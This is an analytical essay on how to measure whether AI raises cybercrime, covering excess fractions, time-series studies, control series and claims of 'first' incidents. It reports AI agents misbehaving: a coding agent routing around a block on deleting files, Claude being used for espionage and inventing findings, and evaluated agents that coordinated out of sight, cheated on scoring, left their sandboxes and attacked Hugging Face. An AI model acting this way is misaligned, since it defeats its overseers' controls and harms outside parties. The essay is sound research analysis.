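For detection to explain the whole rise at Anthropic, the company would have to have become about two and a half times better at finding higher-risk attackers relative to lower-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, so detection probably explains only part of the rise. But the 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic investigated and banned, chosen because they had enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. If investigators began to document serious cases more thoroughly, that would also raise the higher-risk share.

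The scoring may also exaggerate the change. When a threshold lies in the middle of a distribution, a small shift in scores moves many cases across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of only about 6 points would raise the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. A move to agentic coding tools could account for some of that increase, because using them adds more points than using the chat interface. But Guru and colleagues found no significant difference in attackers' risk profiles between interfaces, so this effect is probably small.

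Attackers' requests changed less. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. Requests for finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for malware development fell by 12% and for phishing by 8.6%. This supports the claim that attackers are using AI more for live operations, though the change is modest.

Guru and colleagues explain that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Someone who builds working malware with Claude can score highly without any evidence of a victim, so higher scores don't show that incidents, as this report defines them, have increased. A rising share is also not enough to support the finding that the number of attackers using AI is growing, since a share can rise while the total falls. Even a rising number of banned accounts could reflect attackers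 switching from another provider or opening new accounts after a ban.

Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published in November, similarly reports that attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks. The agreement is useful because the two providers observe different customers, though Google's announcement also promotes a security product based on its own AI.

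Next year's figures from Anthropic will be hard to compare with these, because the company is using the results to improve its detection of high-scoring behaviour. It could keep the figures comparable by also running its old detection system on random samples of accounts from each period.

### The excess fraction

To estimate how many incidents AI caused, epidemiologists would start from the rate ratio, which here is the rate of incidents with AI divided by the rate without it. The excess fraction is the share of incidents above the number expected without AI:

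**excess fraction = (rate ratio − 1) ÷ rate ratio**

If a country had 1,250 frauds in a year and would have had 1,000 without AI, the rate ratio is 1.25 and the excess fraction is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%. If criminals used AI in 60% of the 1,250 frauds, 750 were AI-enabled, but only 250 were excess. Those 250 are 25% of the 1,000 expected frauds and 20% of the 1,250 that occurred. People sometimes mistakenly report the 25% rise as the share of frauds that AI caused.

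Experiments on phishing show how much the rate ratio depends on what AI replaces. Heiding and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, sent people several kinds of email and recorded how many clicked on the link. The rate was 12% for ordinary control emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that AI had produced without help. If a criminal replaces a human expert with AI, the rate ratio is 1 and the excess fraction is zero. If the criminal used to send ordinary emails, the rate ratio is 4.5 and the excess fraction is 78%. (The ratio is the same as in the Microsoft finding that CSIS cited, which may come from this experiment, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

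Much of the benefit seems to come from personalising emails, which AI makes easy. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for information about 7,700 people and had a language model write a tailored email to each. The click rate was almost three times as high for personalised emails as for generic ones, though *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, puts it at 2.4 times. The advantage was about the same whether people or AI had written the generic emails, so it came mostly from AI's research on the recipient rather than its writing.

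This makes it possible to connect the share of emails that use AI with the harm they might cause. If attackers send the same number of emails as before, then:

**rate ratio = 1 + share using AI × (effect per email − 1)**

Hao and colleagues' 14% for business email compromise can illustrate this. If AI made each of those emails 2.4 times as effective, the overall rate ratio would be 1 + 0.14 × 1.4 ≈ 1.20, and the excess fraction about 16%. If AI only corrected the grammar and this made no difference to victims, the excess fraction would be zero. The emails' contents suggest that AI's role in April 2025 was closer to correcting grammar. Criminals who target finance directors also often research them by hand, so AI personalisation may add less than it does to generic phishing. In addition, a click does not always lead to a payment.

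The same formula explains why an early AI effect could go unnoticed. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) observed that phishing reports to the FBI didn't rise notably in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, but acknowledged that attackers might be adopting AI gradually. If they used it for 5% of emails and it made those emails 2.4 times as effective, successful phishing would have risen by only 7%, which changes in reporting could easily hide.

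The assumption about the number of emails is the weakest part of these calculations. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, mainly because each email costs so little. Criminals may therefore send far more emails, and an experiment that compares clicks per email would not measure that increase.

### Substitution, acceleration and defence

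Substitution, the use of AI for crimes that would have happened anyway, doesn't raise the excess fraction if the analyst counts a broad enough category. Suppose a gang switches from phone scams to AI-written romance scams. An analyst who counted only romance scams would find a large excess, though the gang might be cheating no more people than before. An analyst can avoid this by counting every kind of fraud the gang could have switched from.

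Acceleration means that AI brings forward incidents that would have happened later. In an invented example, 100 companies have the same software flaw. Without AI, criminals would attack 50 of them in each half of the year. With AI, they attack 80 in the first half and 20 in the second. The excess fraction for the first half is (1.6 − 1) ÷ 1.6 = 37.5%, but for the whole year it is zero, because the total is still 100. Yet AI affected at least 30 companies, which had less time to fix the flaw, and some might have fixed it if the attacks had come later. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with deaths, because everybody dies eventually, so over a long enough period smoking causes earlier deaths but no excess deaths. An annual count can therefore miss much of AI's effect if AI mainly makes incidents happen sooner.

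AI also helps defenders, so the excess fraction measures a net effect. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives. Models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its purpose was. Suppose there would be 1,000 successful attacks in a year without AI, attackers' use of AI adds 500, and defenders' AI then blocks a fifth of all 1,500. That leaves 1,200 successful attacks, so the rate ratio is 1.2 and the excess fraction is about 17%. But 400 of the 1,200, or 33%, are attacks that AI added and defenders failed to stop. If defenders blocked a third, the total would return to 1,000 and the excess fraction would be zero, although AI would still have caused a third of the successful attacks.

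The right figure depends on the question. The net effect shows whether AI as a whole has left people worse off. A government considering limits on attackers' access to AI needs to know how many attacks that access adds, and the excess fraction understates this whenever AI also strengthens defences.

The excess fraction can also understate harm when it is calculated from incidents instead of losses. If AI left the number of frauds unchanged but raised the average loss by 25%, the excess fraction would be zero for incidents and 20% for losses.

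The excess fraction overstates AI's part when something else raised the rate at the same time, and analysts can't tell from the formula whether that happened. If fraud rose by 25% but a new payment app would have raised it by 10% anyway, the rate ratio for AI is 1.25 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.14, and the excess fraction is 12% instead of 20%.

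## How can a rise be tested against what would have happened anyway?

The excess fraction is only as accurate as the estimate of how many incidents there would have been without AI. Researchers often make that estimate with an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the data from before an event, extend it past the event and compare it with what happened. Social scientists have long used the method to judge new laws, and a well-known early example is about speeding drivers.

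### The Connecticut crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days. In 1956, 284 people died, 12% fewer, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives.

*The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) re-examined the claim using nine years of data instead of two. The fall in deaths in 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before, and only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958. Chance alone could account for much of it. If deaths were independent events, two such years would typically differ by about 25 (√(324 + 284)), and the fall of 40 was only 1.6 times that.

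The crackdown's timing also made a fall likely. Ribicoff acted because 1955 had been unusually bad, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more typical one, whatever the governor does. This is called regression to the mean. Studies that start from ChatGPT's release avoid this problem because the level of cybercrime didn't determine the release date. But a company that launches a defence against AI scams after a record quarter for scams will probably see them fall even if its product doesn't work.

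Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with four neighbouring states. Deaths per head fell in all of them in 1956, and Rhode Island's fell by more than Connecticut's. This was striking evidence against the claim that the crackdown had reduced deaths, but the later years supported that claim. Rhode Island's rate rose steadily until 1959 while Connecticut's kept falling, which regression to the mean doesn't easily explain. Campbell and Ross concluded that Connecticut's decline was sustained but that there was no "unequivocal proof" of its cause.

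Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* uses monthly deaths per mile driven. Glass first had to remove a seasonal pattern, because deaths peaked in winter and usually fell between December and January, when the crackdown began. After that correction, Connecticut's figures alone were inconclusive, but its rate fell by about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles relative to the neighbouring states. Chance would produce a fall at least that large about 6.5% of the time. Glass considered this reliable evidence of a reduction, but he had no way to correct for regression to the mean.

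### The regression equation

A common version of the method uses this equation:

**count = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event + error**

- β₀ is the level at the start of the data.
- β₁ is the trend before the event, such as 10 more reports each week.
- "After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the sudden jump.
- β₃ is the change in the trend. If β₁ is 10 and β₃ is −4, the count grows by 6 a week after the event.

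The counterfactual is the first two terms, β₀ + β₁ × time, which extend the old trend. The estimated effect after *k* weeks is the new line minus this one, which equals β₂ + β₃ × *k*. The equation can't show what caused the difference, because β₂ and β₃ include the effects of everything that changed at about the same time as the event.

### Cybercrime after ChatGPT

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) applied this equation to two public collections of reports, with ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the event. AbuseIPDB collects reports of IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) involved in hacking attempts, spam and other abuse, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

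| | Reported IP addresses per week | Cryptocurrency scam reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 – October 2023 | January 2021 – October 2023 |
| Total | 464,190,074 | 281,115 |
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
| Trend before release (β₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at release (β₂) | **+1,120,000** | **+722** |
| Change in trend (β₃) | −16,670 | +10.2 |

When ChatGPT was released, the old trend had reached about 4.6 million IP addresses and 950 scam reports a week, so the jumps were about 24% and 76%. Both were statistically significant, and Luu and Samuel concluded that generative AI was associated with an increase in cybercrime.

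The paper estimates a jump of 1.12 million IP addresses, which then shrinks by 16,670 every week. After 47 weeks, near the end of the data, the gap between the new trend line and the old one is about 340,000, so 70% of the jump has gone. The paper calls the decline trivial because 16,670 is tiny compared with 1.12 million, but that compares only one week's decline with the whole jump. The weekly decline is estimated imprecisely and could be much smaller, but the figures are weak support for a lasting effect.

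The regression's weekly counts add up to only about 163,000 scam reports, so the regression seems to leave out over 100,000 of the 281,115, and the gap is unexplained.

### Could ChatGPT have caused the jump?

ChatGPT is an implausible cause of such a large, sudden rise in IP addresses. It could help a beginner write a phishing email or a simple program, but it didn't supply the hacked computers and rented servers that attacks come from. For ChatGPT to have caused the rise, criminals would have had to start using it within weeks and then find enough extra machines to raise the worldwide count by a quarter. The equation also allows a jump only on the chosen date, so it may have made a gradual rise over the autumn and winter look like a jump on 30 November.

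The IP data also include only 11 months from before the release, and the series contains just one change from autumn to winter, which is too little to reveal a seasonal pattern. If attacks rise every December, when people shop online, that rise would appear in the equation as an effect of ChatGPT. Glass could remove the winter peak in Connecticut because he had nine years of data.

A growing number of reporters could produce the same jump. AbuseIPDB lets system administrators report addresses by hand or have security software report them automatically through a free interface. If one large hosting company connected its servers, the number of reported addresses could rise sharply overnight with no new attacks. Counting only reports from users who were active throughout the period would remove much of this problem. Changes to the site's rules could also affect the count. AbuseIPDB's *Frequently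 Asked Questions* bans reports of one common type of connection because users can't verify where it came from, and introducing or relaxing such a rule would make counts from before and after the change hard to compare.

The problem is worse for the cryptocurrency data, because Chainabuse didn't exist for about half of the period studied. TRM Labs announced its launch on 18 May 2022, over 16 months after Luu and Samuel's data begin (*TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool*, 2022). Reports dated before then must have come from another source or been entered later by victims. On launch day, the blockchain with the most reports had 249, according to The Block's *TRM Labs unveils community-driven scam reporting platform*. TRM Labs (2023) announced that the platform had received nearly 500,000 reports by October 2023. A new reporting site that becomes popular will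 receive more reports in its second year than in its first, even if ChatGPT has no effect on scams.

FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its customers became obvious targets for fraudsters offering to recover their money, and the publicity may have led other people to report old losses. Luu and Samuel checked whether Bitcoin's price could explain their result, but the price is a poor measure of either effect.

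Neighbouring weeks also tend to have similar counts, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent weeks would. A campaign that raises this week's count will probably raise next week's too. Campbell and Ross warned that standard tests ignore this and find too many significant changes. Luu and Samuel allowed for it in an appendix, where the correlation between one week's unexplained variation and the next week's is about 0.6. At that level, 95 weeks contain about as much information on the average as 24 independent weeks. With this adjustment, both jumps remain significant, but the margin of error for scam reports doubles, and the plausible range runs from 58 to 1,342 extra reports a week. The continuing growth in scam reports after the release is no longer significant.

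Luu and Samuel mention that a control series would help rule out other explanations, but they don't use one. They also don't report testing any placebo dates, which are false release dates used to check the method. An analyst could rerun the regression as if ChatGPT had come out in each week from April to September 2022. If several of those dates produced a jump of a million addresses, the jump on 30 November would be unremarkable. If none did, that would suggest something unusual happened around the end of November, though not that ChatGPT was responsible. The series has only 11 months of data from before the release, so there are few placebo dates to try, which is another reason to want a longer series.

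Luu and Samuel warn against a causal reading because observational data often omit other influences. But they attribute the initial rise to AI and suggest that greater awareness of AI scams and better defences could explain the later decline. Explanations like these would make almost any pattern after the release compatible with an AI effect.

### What criminals discuss with each other

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for an AI effect in a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A keyword search found 97,895 discussion threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these in detail, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

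The researchers found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. People who could already program used chatbots to save time on routine coding, while beginners generally found ready-made attack scripts more useful. Forum members advertised "Dark AI" chatbots without safety restrictions, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that these helped novices build working tools. AI made more difference in businesses that were already heavily automated, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams.

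Discussion of ways around chatbots' restrictions increased only some months after ChatGPT's release, which is also hard to reconcile with the immediate jump that Luu and Samuel report. Criminals could have found uses for the chatbot before they started discussing these methods, but a worldwide increase within weeks would probably have left some trace on the forums.

Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to 10 July 2026. From January 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary software developers were doing. They still used it mostly for generic programming, and many who finished a project complained that they couldn't make money from it. This part of the study rests on less evidence, because the researchers read only 575 threads for it.

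Forums can show what people are trying, but not how many victims they have. Professional fraud gangs and state hackers often work in private, and someone with a profitable method has good reason not to publish it. Hughes and colleagues reply that a successful technique would normally create a market in guides and services, and they found none. That is a good argument about tools that criminals could sell to each other, but it is weaker for an established gang that uses a chatbot to talk to twice as many victims, because the gang has nothing to sell and no need to tell anyone. The researchers acknowledge that their data reveal little about commercial fraud using cloned voices or faked video.

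Report counts can include attacks by people who never post on a forum, but they don't show whether the attackers used AI. A count of IP addresses would also miss a romance scammer who used AI to get more money out of each victim.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Fraud could rise by 10% without any change that forum researchers would call disruptive. The studies also cover different periods. Luu and Samuel's data end in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release, while the forum data continue until July 2026. Neither study can show the effect of AI systems released after its data end.

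### Overdispersion

The square-root rule used above for road deaths assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant average rate, so that counts follow a Poisson distribution. Cybercrime often comes in clusters, as the ransomware totals showed, which makes counts vary more than the rule assumes. A test that ignores this extra variation, called overdispersion, will find too many surges. In an invented example, an agency records 100, 130, 90 and 120 incidents in four quarters, and then 140 in the fifth.

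1. The average of the first four quarters is 110, so the fifth is 30 higher.
2. Under the Poisson assumption, the standard deviation is √110 ≈ 10.5. The new count is 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce one that high only about once in 300 quarters.
3. The four earlier counts actually have a standard deviation of 18.3, so their variance is three times what the Poisson distribution predicts.
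4. The average is itself uncertain, because it comes from only four quarters. Allowing for this increases the standard deviation to 18.3 × √(1 + ¼) ≈ 20.4. The new count is now only about 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

With so little data, the estimate of the variation is also uncertain. If the analyst allows for that too, a count of 140 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. The same count could therefore be reported as a record surge or as an ordinary bad quarter, depending on an assumption about variation that few press releases mention.

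### Effects too small to see

If an analysis finds no significant rise, AI may have had no effect, or its effect may have been too small to detect. To tell these apart, analysts can calculate the smallest detectable effect. This is commonly defined as the smallest change that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate.

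Suppose the agency in the example had eight quarters of data before an AI release and eight after, with the same variation as before. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 18.3 × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 9.1 incidents. The smallest detectable effect would be about 26 incidents a quarter, or 23% of the average. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as much data, or eight years on each side of the release. A gradual trend or similarity between neighbouring quarters would make detection harder. Early AI effects could easily be smaller than 23%, like the 7% rise in the earlier phishing example.

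The same calculation, using the wider errors in the appendix to Luu and Samuel's study, shows that the study could have detected only large jumps. The smallest detectable jump in IP addresses is about 860,000 a week, or 19%. The smallest in scam reports is about 920 a week, which would nearly double the level before the release.

Low sensitivity also makes significant results less trustworthy. In the scam data, only an estimate above roughly 640 extra reports a week would count as significant. If the true jump were 300, the study would either have found no significant increase or reported one more than twice the real size. Journals and newsrooms prefer significant results, so people are more likely to hear about the exaggerated estimates.

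Testing many series creates false alarms. If none of 20 independent types of incident has changed, an analyst who tests each one at a 5% false-alarm rate still has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent change (1 − 0.95²⁰). Repeating the checks every month for a year means 240 tests and about 12 expected false alarms. Security companies track dozens of attack types in dozens of countries, so they can nearly always find a record high to report.

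Analysts who run many tests can limit false alarms by making each test stricter. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 240 tests at about 5%, they would require a change of about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. This makes the smallest detectable effect about 60% larger, so they would miss more real changes. Choosing a few important series to watch is usually better than testing everything and then correcting for the number of tests.

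### What a control series can remove

A control series can help separate an AI effect from other changes that happened at the same time, which longer data and better tests can't do. The other changes must affect the control series, and AI must not. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) describes a study of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. Trends in road deaths changed there in 1982, but not in El Paso, Texas, where the relevant laws didn't change. That made a nationwide cause, such as safer cars, less likely.

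In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used a similar comparison to study misbehaviour by AI systems themselves. They searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or transcripts of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, hiding what they were doing, or both. In one case, a coding agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. A language model scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and counted the cases that scored at least 5.

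The researchers found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with the monthly number rising from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold. People might have been talking about the subject more, so the researchers also counted the posts that passed a loose first screening for such behaviour. These rose from 31,159 to about 53,450, or 1.7-fold, while more general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold.

If incidents had grown only as fast as posts on the subject, there would have been about 111 in the final month. The other 208 need a different explanation. Dividing one increase by the other gives the growth that the control series doesn't account for:

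**4.9 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9**

This is much better evidence than the 4.9-fold rise alone, because it makes general chatter an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. The same language model scored every post, so a change of scorer can't have caused the rise. But the comparison doesn't show that AI systems became more likely to misbehave.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people were using more AI agents, and for longer tasks. Several new agents came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source system that can act on a user's behalf. If the number of tasks given to agents rose 2.9-fold, the rate of misbehaviour per task could have stayed the same. We can't tell from posts on X whether it did, because users seldom post about tasks that went well. AI companies could supply the total number of tasks from their own records.

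The control series could also miss a change in reporting, because the number of posts on the subject tracks how much people discuss misbehaviour but not how well they document it. If users learned to include a full screenshot of what an agent did, more posts would score at least 5 even if misbehaviour had not increased. Small changes in documentation could matter, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5.

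The control series could also remove too much. If agents did misbehave more often, people would post about it more, and some of the 1.7-fold rise would result from the misbehaviour. The true growth after allowing for attention could then exceed 2.9-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use, heavier use and changes in reporting could all have contributed, and that they can't measure how likely a given model is to misbehave.

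### Comparing crimes that AI should and shouldn't help

For fraud, a stronger design would compare crimes that AI should make easier with crimes it should barely affect, using reports to the same agency. *Converging Science and Policy* took a similar approach to test a drink-driving law in Arizona, analysing night-time and daytime crashes separately. Drunk drivers cause a larger share of crashes at night, so an effective law should reduce night-time crashes more.

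Romance scams and impersonation by phone would suit the first group, because they depend on persuasive conversation. The second could include card skimming, in which criminals attach a device to a cash machine or petrol pump. A better complaints website should increase reports of both, whereas a new chatbot should mainly affect the scams. Before looking at the results, the analyst would need to choose the groups and check that reports of the two had risen and fallen together for several years before ChatGPT.

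Another test is to compare the growth of scams across languages. If AI translation removed a barrier for foreign criminals, scams should have grown faster in Finnish or Hungarian than in English, which many scammers already spoke fluently.

In an invented example, impersonation scams rise from 10,000 to 15,000 while card skimming rises 20%, from 5,000 to 6,000. If scams had also risen 20%, there would have been 12,000, so the other 3,000 are the estimated effect of AI.

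This estimate is wrong if criminals move from one crime to the other, which criminologists call displacement. Suppose that without AI both crimes would have risen by 30%, to 13,000 scams and 6,500 cases of skimming. AI then leads some skimmers to switch to scams and also makes new scams possible.

| | Without AI | Criminals who switch | New crimes due to AI | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation scams | 13,000 | +500 | +1,500 | 15,000 |
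| Card skimming | 6,500 | −500 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Total | 19,500 | 0 | +1,500 | 21,000 |

AI added 1,500 crimes, but the comparison gives an estimate of 3,000. The estimate is too high because displacement added 500 scams and reduced the control series, which made the expected number of scams 1,000 too low. Counting both crimes together would avoid this error, but the analyst would then need another control series to estimate what the total would have been without AI.

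Spillover to the comparison group can also hide an effect. Campbell and Ross pointed out that Connecticut's crackdown may have slowed drivers in neighbouring states too, in which case comparing the states would understate its effect. A skimming gang could likewise use a chatbot to write software or manage its accounts. The forum study found that criminals used AI mainly for such routine work, so there may be few crimes that AI doesn't help at all.

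Choosing a control series therefore involves a compromise. Crimes that resemble AI-assisted scams have similar victims and reporting systems, but criminals can easily switch between the two types of crime. Burglars are less likely to switch to online fraud, but burglary victims report to different people and for different reasons, often because their insurer requires it. Using several control series with different weaknesses would help, because displacement and reporting changes are unlikely to distort them all in the same way.

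## When is an incident new in kind, and when is it only the latest or largest?

Some of the strongest claims about AI rest on one or a few incidents, too few for a time series. Reporters and companies describe these incidents as the first of their kind, the largest ever or part of a wave. Analysts have to search for earlier cases to check a "first". They can check a "largest" or a "wave" only if they know how often new records and clusters of unrelated incidents occur when nothing has changed.

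### Searching for precedents

Analysts can test a claim of novelty in four steps:

1. Name the feature that is supposed to be new. An attack can be new in its method, its autonomy (how much happens without human direction), its scale, its speed, its target or the actor behind it.
2. Choose the reference class, which is the set of earlier events in which a precedent would count.
3. Search that class, including for cases that people described in different words at the time.
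4. Report which records the search covered and what they would probably miss.

A reviewer has to choose the class of incidents before searching for precedents, because anyone who has already found a precedent can exclude it by narrowing the class. The claim about the Nimda virus, for instance, was true only if worms didn't count.

Almost any incident is a first if enough of its features are combined. If an analyst sorts incidents by the six features above, with five options for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations. Even if each of the 9,001 incidents in the three combined AI databases had a different combination, at least 6,600 combinations would have no incidents. Calling an incident "the first attack to combine" several features is therefore usually accurate but seldom informative.

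Failing to find a precedent is weak evidence that an incident is new if the records are thin, as incident databases are. If three precedents exist and each has a 30% chance of appearing in the records, a search will miss all of them about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). Two people who search separately can estimate how many cases they missed. Suppose the first finds 20 relevant cases and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's cases, so 15 is probably about half of the total, which suggests 30 cases. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing. The estimate leaves out cases that neither person could have found, such as an intrusion the victim kept secret.

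Records can also be wrong. ASIS's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* calls a 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid Stuxnet, but Stuxnet was different malware, built to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. Someone searching for precedents by name would put the Ukraine attack in the wrong class.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code for most of the work and broken into a handful of the targets. Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention, and called it the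 first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets for intelligence collection.

The word "documented" matters, because spies work in secret and Anthropic can see only how people use Claude. The Live Science headline *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* omits the word, which widens the claim. Even by Anthropic's account, AI-assisted attacks were not new, since it had found intrusions a few months earlier in which people directed Claude more closely.

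Most features of the campaign had precedents. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and state spies had been breaking into companies and government agencies for decades. The campaign was also far smaller and slower than the major computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) lists 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million systems in 2000. In 2017, WannaCry infected about 230,000 in seven hours, or 33,000 an hour, before it was halted by a kill switch that its makers had accidentally included. The campaign ran at several operations per second, according to Anthropic's logs. That rate is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands, but it is ordinary for software.

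Autonomy is the feature most likely to be new, but "without human intervention" is too broad a description. Worms have spread without human direction since at least the Morris worm of 1988, which Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* lists among past internet-wide disasters. In 2016 part of Kyiv lost power in the first known blackout caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Those programs followed fixed instructions, whereas Claude chose its next steps according to what it found in each network and sorted the stolen data by its value to the attackers. A researcher quoted by Scientific American drew the same distinction for an AI-powered worm built in an isolated laboratory, saying that it could learn while earlier worms could only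 follow their designers' instructions.

How autonomous Claude was depends partly on the unit of measurement. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. If analysts counted operations, a simple network scanner would score over 99%, because it sends thousands of probes for each command a person types. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time was between 1% and 14%. In those minutes the operator approved the break-in, and people had also chosen the targets.

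Other researchers doubted the account. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had not published the digital traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers, according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him, The Stack reports. LeCun's objection is about motive and doesn't bear on what happened. Beaumont's is more serious because outsiders can't confirm the number of victims or the division of labour without evidence from a source other than Anthropic.

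A third doubt is now weaker. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could. Claude's performance was uneven, and Anthropic reported that it sometimes invented findings, including login details that didn't work. But AI agents have since carried out a break-in that outside investigators examined. That makes the 2025 account more plausible, though it doesn't confirm the details.

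### The Hugging Face break-in of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed environments) were using a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on a whole set of hacking exercises, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

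The Decoder reports that Anthropic had already disclosed similar cases of agents leaving sandboxes to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The coordination among hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated may be new, and so may the attack on an outside company that nobody had told them to attack. An analyst would need to check each of METR's cases for the same feature before calling either one a first.

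Worms are only partial precedents for the incident with OpenAI's agents. The Conficker worm built a network of about 10 million hijacked computers in 2008, but it did so for a criminal group to control. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, also damaged companies in Russia, so software had already hit unintended victims. But NotPetya's makers wanted it to spread and do damage, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay inside their sandboxes during the hacking exercises it had given them.

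| Feature | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Precedented: standard tools | Sandbox escape precedented; coordination among hundreds of agents possibly new |
| Autonomy | Possibly new: AI adapted its steps, people chose the targets | Probably new: no person chose to attack anyone outside the test |
| Scale | Precedented: worms hit far more systems | Precedented by victims; possibly new by number of AI agents |
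| Speed | Precedented | Precedented |
| Target | Precedented | Precedented: criminals and spies often attack technology companies |
| Actor | Precedented: state spies | Possibly new: a developer's own agents under evaluation |

The evidence for the second column is stronger than for the first because people from outside the company examined it. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their findings, but they said that, apart from redactions they pointed out, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their focus on 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, is a more relevant limit for judging novelty. That period mostly excluded earlier incidents during training, which are an obvious place to look for precedents.

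An incident can deserve attention without being the first of its kind. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied eight criteria to ten AI incidents to decide which needed international coordination. A case of AI-assisted state espionage qualified immediately, although none of the criteria concerns novelty.

### When the count is zero

For some feared incidents, a search finds no precedent because none has happened. A count of zero still limits how common they can be. If events occur independently at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

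**upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n* events a year**

*US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its electricity grid as of March 2026. Counting from the first Ukrainian blackout in December 2015, that is about ten years, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 0.3 a year, or one breach every three to four years. Ten years without a breach are therefore compatible with a rate that most people would find alarming. Four years without a given kind of AI-run attack would be even weaker evidence of a low rate. The upper bound would be 0.75 a year, and at that rate the chance of at least one attack in any given year is 53%.

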